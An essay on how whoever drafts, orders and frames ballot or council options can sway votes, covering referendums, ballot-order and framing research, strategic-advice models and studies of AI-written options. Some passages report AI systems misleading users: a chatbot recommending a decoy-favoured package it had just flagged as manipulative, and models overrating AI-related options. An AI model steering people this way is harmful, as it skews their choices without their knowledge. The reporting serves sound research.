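Polls at the time found more support for sovereignty with a partnership than for outright independence, and some yes voters expected Quebec to remain part of Canada. The question's design may therefore have hidden a larger majority against independence. The polls are fairly good evidence of this, but they don't show that the wording misled everyone who preferred the softer version. Partnership was a real policy of the yes side, but Quebec could only offer it, and Canada could refuse.

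In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a province could not secede unilaterally, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. Parliament passed the Clarity Act two years later. When a province publishes a question on secession, the House of Commons has 30 days to decide whether it is clear. The Act rules out questions that ask only for a mandate to negotiate or that obscure the issue by combining secession with other arrangements, such as a partnership. After the vote, the House also decides whether the majority was clear enough, but the Act sets no fixed percentage.

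Both Quebec questions would probably fail the Act's clarity test. Supporters can argue that the Act protects voters from approving secession by accident. Quebec's government objected that federal politicians should not judge a question put to Quebecers, and its legislature passed a law declaring that a simple majority is enough. The Act puts one interested party, the House of Commons, in charge of checking another, though the House is more accountable than a hidden filter in an operator's software.

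### Who writes the ballot in US states

Many US voters see a short title or summary on the ballot instead of the full legal text. Depending on the state, an attorney general, a secretary of state, an elections board or the legislature may write it. These officials often have a position on the measure, and the losing side often sues.

In 2023 Ohio's Ballot Board described an abortion-rights amendment using "unborn child" where the amendment's text used "fetus". The state's Supreme Court let the phrase stand, and the amendment passed with about 57% of the vote. A 2024 amendment would have had a citizens' commission draw electoral districts. Its sponsors wanted to ban partisan gerrymandering, but the board wrote on the ballot that the commission would be "required to gerrymander". The court allowed this wording by four votes to three, and the amendment lost with about 46% of the vote.

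Hostile wording may hurt a measure about an unfamiliar procedure more than one about abortion, on which most people already have a view. But the two measures differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Courts can intervene after a vote, but this is awkward because they have to guess what voters would have done if the wording had been different. In 1997 opponents of affirmative action in Houston petitioned for a ban on discrimination and preferential treatment by the city. The city council instead asked voters whether to end affirmative action for women and minorities, and voters said no. A judge later voided the election because of the wording. In 1999 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that a court can order misleading language corrected before people vote.

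New York moved in the other direction in June 2026, when a new law transferred the job of writing plain-language summaries of constitutional amendments from its bipartisan elections board to the legislature, which also proposes the amendments. The law also removed a compulsory period for public comment. Newsday's editorial *New York ballot wording change is the wrong move* (2026) quotes civic groups that expect lawmakers to write questions that tilt voters towards yes. Democrats control the legislature and want voters to approve an amendment on redistricting in 2027. That vote could offer some evidence of the law's effect, but the result alone will not settle the question because there will be no neutral version for comparison.

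### When wording changes votes

Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan (2015) ran a survey experiment that showed people different descriptions of the same ballot measures. The descriptions could change how people voted, but the effect shrank sharply, and sometimes disappeared, when people also had the kind of information that campaigns provide. Informed voters need the ballot text less because they can rely on other information, such as who supports a measure.

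This fits what happened in Alberta, where support for yes fell on every question during the campaign, although the campaign also gave people reasons to vote no that were unrelated to wording. It also suggests that wording is most dangerous when a question gets little debate. A referendum on independence gets months of debate, but the ninth item on a council's agenda may get none, and councillors may know nothing about it beyond the text in front of them.

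Voters can now ask an AI system what a referendum question means, but the answer may depend on when and how they ask. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that Google's AI Overview and ChatGPT gave inconsistent and sometimes contradictory answers to the same questions about the Alberta referendum. Two voters with the same ballot may therefore have read quite different explanations of it.

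AI also makes it easier to search for favourable wording. An LLM can write fifty versions of a question in a minute, and an operator can test them all and use whichever gets the most support. Testing the versions is harder than writing them. Suppose all fifty are equally effective and the operator shows each to 1,000 people. On average, the version that scores highest will look about 3.5 percentage points better than it is, by luck alone. A careful operator would therefore test the winner again on new people. An electoral commission could use the same method to find versions that make little difference to how people vote.

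### The option that was not there

The UK Electoral Commission could improve the wording of the Scottish referendum question but could not add a third answer, because the British and Scottish governments had agreed in 2012 to a single question on independence. Many Scots preferred a much stronger Scottish parliament inside the United Kingdom. If people's preferences lie along a line from less autonomy to more, that middle option may have been the Condorcet winner. The evidence for this is fairly good, since polls that offered the option found plenty of support, although "more powers" meant different things to different people. Days before the vote, the leaders of the three main UK parties promised the Scottish parliament more powers, so some people voted no in the hope of getting them.

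Leaving an option off a referendum ballot can hide what a majority wants. In 2021 Alberta asked voters whether to adopt daylight saving time all year. According to CTV News' *Alberta barely rejects permanent daylight time; majority supports ending equalization*, no won with 50.1%, a lead of fewer than 3,000 votes, so Albertans still change their clocks twice a year. But the ballot had no option for permanent standard time. If about 1,500 of the people who voted no wanted that option, then a majority of voters wanted to stop changing the clocks. There were probably more than 1,500, though the ballots can't confirm it.

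In 1980, Swedish voters chose among three plans for nuclear power, all of which would eventually end it. The plans called Line 1 and Line 2 would let the country complete and use twelve reactors before phasing them out. Line 2, which the Social Democrats supported, added public ownership of major power plants. Line 3 would close the six working reactors within ten years. Line 1 got 18.9% of the vote, Line 2 got 39.1% and Line 3 got 38.7%. The remaining ballots were blank.

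Almost 97% of voters chose a phase-out because every option on the ballot was a phase-out. This design may have hidden a majority for keeping nuclear power indefinitely, but the evidence for that is weak. In 2010 Parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones, but public opinion could have changed in the thirty years after the referendum.

There is better evidence that the ballot also came close to hiding another majority. Lines 1 and 2 had nearly the same nuclear policy and together got 58% of the vote. If another 0.4% of voters had chosen Line 3, it would have come first even though most voters preferred a slower phase-out. Because the vote was advisory, parliament could still have added the votes for Lines 1 and 2 together, but if the largest group had automatically won, the result would have been the fast closure.

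In Australia's 1999 referendum, voters could replace the Queen with a president appointed by a two-thirds majority of parliament, or keep the monarchy. The republic lost by 55% to 45%. Polls usually found more support than this for a republic in general, but many republicans wanted to elect the president themselves, and some campaigned for a no vote.

The following made-up electorate would produce the same result:

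| Share of voters | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Monarchy | Appointed president | Elected president |
| 25% | Appointed president | Elected president | Monarchy |
| 20% | Elected president | Appointed president | Monarchy |
| 15% | Elected president | Monarchy | Appointed president |

The monarchy beats an appointed president 55–45, although 60% of voters rank some kind of republic first. An elected president would beat the monarchy 60–40 but lose to an appointed one 65–35, so majority preferences form a cycle. In such a case, whoever chooses which kind of republic to put on the ballot also decides whether Australia becomes a republic.

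There is fairly strong evidence that a majority wanted a republic in principle, but it is much less certain that any particular republic would have won. In the example, an elected president loses to the monarchy if more than 10 of the 25 points in the second row come from people who would rather keep the Queen than have a politician elected president. A deliberative poll held shortly before the vote adds to the doubt, because participants moved away from an elected president and towards the appointed one after a weekend of discussion with experts.

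A constitutional convention, half of whose delegates were elected, had chosen the model, though many people blamed the prime minister, John Howard, a monarchist. Asking first whether people wanted a republic would have had a different weakness, because it would have combined the supporters of two models into a majority that might have split once voters had to choose between them.

In a 2015 referendum, New Zealand voters chose their preferred alternative flag, and in a second referendum in 2016 they chose between it and the existing one. The public had submitted more than 10,000 designs, and an official panel picked four. Parliament added a fifth, Red Peak, after a social media campaign. Three of the five showed a silver fern, and two of those were the same design in different colours.

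New Zealand asked people to rank the proposed flag designs, which reduced the risk that the red, white and blue version and the black, white and blue version would split the vote. The version with red led on first preferences, but the one with black won 50.6% to 49.4% after transfers. In the second referendum, 56.7% voted to keep the existing flag.

The panel may have left out a design that would have won. Such a design would have needed to win over about one in eight of the people who voted for the existing flag, without losing anyone who voted for the new one. Little evidence suggests that any design could have done this, and polls had usually found a majority against change. Some people may also have voted against changing the flag because the prime minister, John Key, supported it. The final vote limited the effect of a poor shortlist, because voters who disliked the panel's choices could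 keep the existing flag.

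## Order, defaults and descriptions of options

Even when the set of options is fixed, whoever lays out the page decides which option comes first, whether a box is already ticked and how to describe each option. These details can affect what people choose, but the measured effects range from nothing to about 50 percentage points, and some well-known results have been hard to replicate.

### First place on the ballot

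California provides a good test of ballot order. Since 1975 officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet at random before each statewide election and used the result to order the candidates. Whoever comes first in one of the state's 80 assembly districts then moves to last place in the next. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this rotation to estimate how much 473 candidates gained from first place between 1978 and 2002. The table shows the average gain in percentage points:

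| Candidate | General election | Primary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrat | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.2 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The two figures close to zero are well within the margin of error. Ho and Imai suggest that considering each candidate takes effort, so some voters stop at the first acceptable name. A party label saves effort in a general election but helps little in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Ho and Imai estimate that ballot order may have changed the winner in up to 12% of the primaries.

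Earlier researchers had found a much larger effect in the 2000 presidential election, when George W. Bush did 9 points better in the California districts that listed him first on the ballot than in those that listed him last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of voters registered as Republicans, which the ballot could not have affected. By chance, the districts that listed Bush first were more Republican. The dispute over major-party candidates continued, and *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in California, reports a small effect whichever statistical method one uses.

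*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) studied more than 29,000 nonpartisan local elections in California. Being listed first on the ballot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. The gain was larger for obscure offices such as treasurer and clerk, and too small to distinguish from zero for mayors.

Policy options on an AI-generated list usually have no party labels and may be unfamiliar to voters. They therefore resemble candidates for an obscure local office, and a gain of one to three points for the first option is a reasonable guess. The guess does not apply to a series of yes-or-no questions. Texas has drawn the order of its ballot propositions by lot since 1986, and across 240 propositions up to 2015, those near the top did no better than those near the bottom. A tired voter can pick the first acceptable option on a list, but one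 who stops partway through a series of questions just leaves the rest blank.

### Preselected options

A *default* is the option that applies to someone who does nothing. The reversion point is a default for the whole electorate, and even perfectly rational voters have to take it into account. A psychological default affects individuals who could easily choose something else, for example by unticking a box.

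*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied greatly, with 46 datasets showing a clear positive effect, ten no clear effect and two a negative one.

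Some people keep a default because they treat it as a recommendation, others because they see it as what they already have, and others to avoid the effort of changing it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. An AI system that labels one option "recommended" may therefore produce part of the default effect without preselecting anything.

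In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the default option had little or no advantage. Councillors who receive a long AI-written document an hour before the vote are thus more exposed to the influence of its defaults than those who receive it a week before.

An ordinary ballot has no option selected in advance, and people who don't vote aren't counted towards any option. Defaults are more likely to matter in a committee that adopts the recommended option unless someone objects, or on a site like Habermolt, where an AI agent ranks statements for users who rarely correct it. Neither situation is much like the consumer and health decisions in many default studies, so the 27-point average is only a rough guide.

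### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read the same options described in terms of deaths, so the certain programme meant that "400 people will die". Only 22% of them chose the certain programme.

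Tversky and Kahneman explained this 50-point difference by arguing that people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. A council could face a similar choice between a flood defence that will certainly protect 200 of 600 homes and a riskier design that might protect all or none. An AI-written summary that describes the first as "leaving 400 homes to flood" would be accurate but could make the riskier design more popular.

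One objection is that the two versions may not mean the same thing, because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested this on their blog Data Colada by making the numbers exact, and the effect survived. It does seem smaller than the original experiment suggested. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a replication by 36 research teams found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size.

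Gaines also ran a version about Covid-19 restrictions with 1,000 Americans in 2020. The difference was only about 5 points, which could have been chance. Among respondents who knew someone who had died of Covid, it was about 20 points, but there were too few of them to be sure. This is weak evidence against the idea that the overall difference may be small because people think harder about a real danger. Most other replications during the pandemic found substantial effects.

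Opposing descriptions can weaken framing effects. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman gave some participants a competing description and had others discuss the problem in groups. Competing descriptions and discussion among people who had read different versions both greatly reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it. Discussion reduced it less when everyone had read the same version. This is a problem for a council whose members all rely on one AI-written summary, because no member brings a different description to the debate.

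Printing both descriptions of an option may not make the result neutral. In Gaines's survey, people who read about both lives saved and deaths chose the certain option more often than people who read about only one.

### Decoys and compromises

Suppose one supermarket offers £500,000 a year and 40 jobs for the railway site, while another offers £300,000 and 80 jobs. A setter who favours the second could add an offer of £280,000 and 70 jobs. This is a *decoy*, because it is worse than the second offer in both respects but beats the first on jobs. It may make the second offer look better. Alternatively, the setter could make the second offer the middle one by adding an offer of £100,000 and 120 jobs. People tend to prefer a middle option, which is called the *compromise effect*.

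Most research on these effects concerns consumer products. In *Decoy Alternatives in Policy Choices* (1997), the political scientist Kaisa Herne tested for them using hypothetical policies and found evidence of both. This suggests that the straw-man options Henry Kissinger complained about could do more than hide the fact that there is only one real option.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing decoy effects. In 2014 Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable one. Shane Frederick and colleagues found the same year that the effect often disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the products instead of comparing numbers. Defenders replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong preference beforehand. If they are right, a decoy should work fairly well in an AI-written table that scores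 every option on the same few criteria, though councillors with firm views should be hard to sway.

### The dispute over average effects

Defaults, framing and decoys are often called *nudges* because they change how people encounter a choice without changing the options or incentives. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of that size would move about 20 people in every hundred.

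Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data to correct for journals' preference for studies that find an effect, which tends to make the average of published results too high. They estimated a much lower average of 0.04, or about 2 people in every hundred, and could not rule out zero. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the evidence was too weak to show whether they had an effect.

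Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied a different method to their default studies, the average effect rose, though they advised caution because the results varied so much. A better check is to use trials whose results are available whether or not they succeeded. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 such trials by two US "nudge units", which test these kinds of changes for governments. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Hardly any of the nudge units' trials tested defaults, so defaults could still have larger effects.

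The ballot-order estimates are more trustworthy than most, because officials publish election results no matter who wins. The other effects are probably smaller than the famous experiments suggest, unless the choice is rushed or people care little about the outcome.

### Text written by language models

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan et al., 2026) tested how AI-written analyses affect medical decisions. The 162 participants, who reported medical training or experience, answered questions from a US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight LLMs and could then change their answers. They changed 27.58% of their answers on average, and in 2.81% of cases they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Overall, the analyses raised accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%.

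These figures combine the effect of wording with that of the facts and arguments in the analyses, which gave people good reasons to change their minds. To isolate wording, Cheng and colleagues had each model present the same facts in its own style. They replaced the human readers with two simulated ones, one told to reason carefully and the other to show common human biases. The two disagreed on only 1.1% of questions after reading GPT-5.1's text, but on up to 16% after reading text from the weakest models. This suggests that stronger models' wording does little damage on exam questions, although simulated readers are weak evidence of how people behave. Policy choices also have no answer key, so it would be harder to tell which changes of mind were mistakes.

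Summaries can introduce a slant unprompted. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that LLM output changed the sentiment of its source in 26.42% of cases, for example by making a neutral text sound positive. In 10.12% of cases, the models emphasised material from earlier in the prompt. The order in which an operator supplies documents could therefore affect a summary in ways that voters never see. People were also 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an LLM's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. A summary that makes one policy option sound better than its full text does could have a similar effect on voters, although voting on a policy differs from buying a product.

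Asking an AI system for advice does not reliably correct these effects. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, gave 3,793 adults a choice of magazine subscriptions. Some saw a cheap online subscription and an expensive package that included print. Others also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the package. Without AI, the decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points, apparently because some people chose the decoy itself. It did not make more people choose the package.

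When participants had to consult a chatbot before answering, the decoy reduced the cheap subscription's share by about 30 percentage points. In user tests, the chatbot sometimes correctly explained that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive package, then recommended that package anyway. It appeared to reduce other errors, such as sticking with a booked meeting room because of money already spent. But only 70% of participants who had to consult the chatbot finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without AI, and the Behavioural Insights Team calculated that this difference could, at worst, reverse some of its results.

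### When a few points matter

In a vote between two options, moving one point from the leader to the rival narrows the gap by two points. A presentation effect therefore changes the winner if it is larger than half the leader's margin:

| Points moved from the leader | 51–49 becomes | 60–40 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (first place in a nonpartisan general election) | 49–51 | 58–42 |
| 3 | 48–52 | 57–43 |
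| 5 (framing in Gaines's survey) | 46–54 | 55–45 |
| 27 (average effect of a default) | 24–76 | 33–67 |

A shift of 3 points decides the close vote but not the other. The 27 points are the difference between the results with a default in favour of an option and with a default against it, so the shift from a neutral form would probably be smaller.

Close results are common enough that small order effects can change who wins. In the local elections that Freeder and colleagues studied, being listed first added about 1.4 percentage points to a candidate's vote share but about 5 points to their chance of winning. *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects* estimates that ballot order gave the first-listed candidate a seat in more than 5% of the California local elections it covers. A long list of similar policies could be especially sensitive to order, because the leading option may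 be only a point or two ahead.

The way options are presented is also more likely to decide a vote when there are many voters. Suppose each voter is equally likely to choose either of two options, and the presentation raises the chance of choosing one of them to 53%. In an electorate of 10,000 independent voters, that option is almost certain to win. In a council of 15, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to about 59%, because a few councillors' views can easily outweigh the effect. An operator that uses the same layout for hundreds of councils would still change the result in many of them. It could largely cancel the advantage of first place by randomizing the order separately for each voter.

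## When voters know less than whoever drafts the options

The voters in the examples so far knew what each option would do. A council choosing a lease for the railway site has to rely on estimates of rent, traffic and the cost of clearing the ground, and the drafter may be the only one who has studied them.

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, modelled this problem with a congressional committee as the drafter. They separate a policy from its result:

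outcome = policy + unknown.

In their example, Congress sets farm subsidies (the policy), but farmers also have other income, which Congress doesn't control (the unknown). An agriculture committee can learn the unknown by holding hearings or assigning staff, which uses its own time and resources. The other members can see whether the committee did this work, but not what it found. They also know that the committee wants higher farm income than they do.

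### When voters can believe the drafter

Suppose voters want an outcome of 50, and the unknown is equally likely to be −20 or +20. Only the drafter knows which. Under an open rule, voters can rewrite any proposal, so the drafter is in effect only advising them. Voters will set the policy at 70 if they believe the unknown is −20 and at 30 if they believe it is +20.

Take a drafter who wants an outcome above 50. If the unknown really is −20, lying would bring the outcome down to 10, so the drafter tells the truth. If it is +20, lying may pay:

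| Drafter's report when the unknown is +20 | Policy | Outcome | Distance from 60 | Distance from 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +20 (true) | 30 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| −20 (false) | 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 |

A drafter who wants an outcome of 60 is better off telling the truth, while one who wants 80 is better off lying. The threshold is 70, halfway between the outcome when the drafter tells the truth and the outcome when the drafter lies. Voters who know that the drafter wants 80 will ignore the report and set the policy at 50, so the outcome will be 30 or 70. If doubling the size of a miss makes it more than twice as bad, as Gilligan and Krehbiel assume, the drafter and the voters would both prefer a certain outcome of 50 to that gamble, but the drafter has no way to make a promise of honesty believable.

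When the unknown can take many values, even a small difference in aims prevents the drafter from credibly reporting the exact value. Suppose the unknown can be anything from −20 to +20, and the drafter wants 54. If voters took the drafter's figure at face value, the drafter would always report 4 too low. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. This drafter can convey at most two ranges, −20 to +8 and +8 to +20. If the unknown is exactly +8, reporting the lower range leads to an outcome of 64 and reporting the upper one leads to 44. Both are 10 away from 54, so the drafter has no preference between the two reports.

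The lower range, which justifies a higher policy, is more than twice as wide as the upper one. Voters therefore learn more when the drafter reports something inconvenient. In the farm example, Congress learns little about farmers' other income from a request for large subsidies and more from a request for small ones.

The number of ranges falls as interests diverge. If *b* is the gap between what the drafter and the voters want, as a share of the unknown's full span, the maximum is

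−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up.

The span here is 40, so a gap of 2 allows three ranges and a gap of 4 allows two. A gap of 10 or more allows only one, so voters learn nothing from the advice.

### What voters get from a closed rule

Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that a legislature may give up its right to amend because a closed rule lets the drafter reveal the facts without losing control of the result.

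Suppose the status quo policy is 50, the drafter wants an outcome of 54, and the unknown is +15. Keeping the status quo would produce an outcome of 65. The drafter proposes 39, which produces 54, and voters accept because 54 is better for them than 65. They can also infer from the proposal that the unknown is +15. Under an open rule they would use that information to change 39 to 35, so the drafter would not have proposed 39.

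In return, voters accept an average outcome of 54 instead of 50. They also remain partly uninformed when the unknown is between −12 and +4, because the status quo then serves them too well for the drafter to get exactly 54.

The next table shows the typical distance between the outcome and 50 for drafters with different aims, calculated from the model's formulas. Typical distance here means the square root of the average squared distance.

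| What the drafter wants | Informed drafter, closed rule | Informed drafter, open rule | Uninformed drafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| 54 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| 57 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 15.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

If the drafter wants 52 or 54, voters do better under a closed rule even if the drafter would have studied the facts anyway. If the drafter wants 57, a closed rule is worth granting only if the drafter would not study the facts without it. Learning the facts is worth about 2.7 times as much to this drafter under a closed rule, so the drafter has more reason to study them. If the drafter wants 60, voters should keep the right to amend.

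AI could change this calculation by making research easier. A drafter who wants 57 may then study the facts under either rule, in which case voters would no longer need to offer a closed rule as a reward for research. Voters would still have a reason to use a closed rule with a drafter who wants 54, because that drafter reveals more when voters cannot amend the proposal.

In the model, voters are assumed to choose the rule before they see the proposal and then keep to it. Otherwise they could promise a closed rule, learn the facts from the proposal and amend it anyway. The US House, however, votes on the rule after the committee has reported its bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel reply that party leaders and the Rules Committee, who care about their reputations, can make something close to a binding promise. A council may find it harder to make such a promise to a drafter it has never dealt with.

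Voters can also pay for the research themselves or choose a drafter whose aims are closer to theirs. In the 1970s, after several sessions had ended without a national energy law, the House tried all these remedies together. It set up a special energy committee with extra staff and relatively moderate members, and allowed only that committee's amendments. The legislation passed, which fits the model, but we can't tell from this one case which change was responsible.

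### Adding a second adviser

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study a decision-maker who consults two experts, one after the other. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. With opposed biases, a longer debate that allows rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

A simpler version, in which the advisers report at the same time, shows why opposition helps. Suppose one adviser wants 54 and the other wants 46, with the unknown again between −20 and +20. Voters can trust the first adviser to say when the unknown is above +12, because that report leads to a lower policy. They can trust the second to say when it is below −12. If neither adviser makes such a report, the unknown is between −12 and +12. The typical miss under an open rule falls from 7.0 with one adviser to 5.6 with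 both.

Voters can do better still when a decision involves several issues and they have more than one adviser. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that they can then usually learn everything the advisers know, even if the conflict of interest is very large. Suppose a council wants outcomes of 50 for buses and 50 for libraries, and a separate unknown factor affects each outcome. The head of buses wants 90 for buses but agrees with the council about libraries, while the head of libraries wants 90 for libraries but agrees about buses. The council can ask each head about the factor affecting the other's service. Neither gains by lying, because a false answer would change only the outcome on which that person already agrees with the council.

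If the head of buses also wanted 60 for libraries, the council would have to ask about a suitable combination of the two unknowns. The method fails if the advisers disagree with the council along a single line, for example if one wants more of both services and the other wants less of both in the same proportion.

An earlier version of the paper, Battaglini (1999), discusses the 1977 US House debate over the Clean Air Act. Environmental groups presented evidence about health, and their opponents presented evidence about jobs in the car industry. The House learned a good deal, but the method in the bus and library example would have had the environmental groups report on jobs and their opponents report on health. If the industry disagreed with the House only about jobs, members had more reason to trust what it said about health.

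The 1999 version assumes that the advisers know the unknowns exactly, that the unknowns can take any value, however extreme, and that the decision-maker knows what each adviser wants. In the basic case the advisers report simultaneously or in private, though reports in sequence can work under an extra condition. The result still holds if the advisers occasionally make mistakes, as long as one adviser's mistakes are independent of the other's.

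### AI advisers with unclear aims

A council may know that its property department wants revenue, but it often can't tell how a language model is biased or what the operator has instructed it to favour. If the drafter wants 80 but councillors think it wants only 60, they will believe the false report in the first example and end up with 90.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs in Crawford and Sobel's game. A model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a listener who wanted to guess it. The model's stated reward was highest if the guess was too high by a fixed amount, the bias. The models generally reported the true number plus the bias, rather than the vague ranges that the theory predicts. With the smallest bias, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Whether the instructions emphasised reward or honesty made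 almost no difference.

This is reassuring only if the listener knows the bias and can subtract it. The listener in the study was a statistical program that had learned from earlier messages paired with the true numbers. Councillors rarely have such a record, since they may wait years to learn what a policy did and never learn what the rejected options would have done. Vagueness would also have lowered the models' reward with this listener, so the test doesn't show how they would behave if vagueness raised it. Some models were able to be vague, since the reasoning models often stated the correct ranges when the researchers told them how many to use.

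Competition between AI companies might reduce the need for unbiased advisers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several AI systems, each favouring one manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has a system, the biases cancel out. Under certain conditions, the doctor does about as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser.

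The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own. If a council wants 50, advisers who want 30 and 70 meet this condition, but advisers who want 60, 70 and 80 don't, because every mixture of their aims is at least 60. When Collina and colleagues compared LLMs' answers with opinion-poll responses, a mixture of models matched people's views better than any single model. This supports using several models when the problem is differing aims, but using several doesn't help if they all have the same facts wrong.

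### AI models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies.

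Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The majority of the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed, but nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

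Forecasting is closer to what a council needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

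Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 openly available models to infer whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

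The gain is so small because a modest drop in correlation removes few of the shared errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate can matter more than finding a less similar partner.

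Models' recommendations can overlap too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% that random rankings would produce. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But if a council asks several models to draw up shortlists from sixty proposals, a good proposal that one model rejects may well be missing from the other lists too.

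Most of these tests used questions with known answers, and many of the models are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the number they share may be falling. But if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, comparing models will be a poorer way to catch the mistakes that remain.

Comparing models can still show a council which answers to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so voting often missed a correct answer that some model had given. If one model estimates a much lower rent for the railway site than the others, the council should find out why before it averages the figures.

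A council can also create opposed advisers by instructing one model to argue for the supermarket lease and another to argue against it. These instructions encourage each model to raise facts that the other leaves out. But if both wrongly treat the ground as uncontaminated, neither will mention the cost of cleaning it up, and the council will need someone to test the soil.

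## What tests of AI-generated options have found

Researchers have tested AI systems on several steps in making a menu, such as suggesting ideas, scoring proposals and guiding a discussion. Few tests involve legislation, and even fewer end with people voting.

### What models put on a list

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and business ideas. Each of the 100 prompts requested five recommendations, best first. AI-related options appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first, with an average position of 1.23 when they appeared. Nearly every list of fields of study or business ideas included one, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

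These were personal and business questions, not legislative ones. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear on such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues call the result prominence rather than bias. To look for bias, they asked the models to predict salaries and compared the predictions with US records for 2,004 jobs. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. In 495 pairs of jobs, replacing the ordinary job title with the AI-related one raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, although the real difference was 2.7%.

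Scoring policy options often requires similar estimates. If a model overestimates the savings from "AI-managed traffic lights" in the same way, that option could outscore a better one. The study didn't test this, but a council could do so by scoring the same proposal with and without the word "AI".

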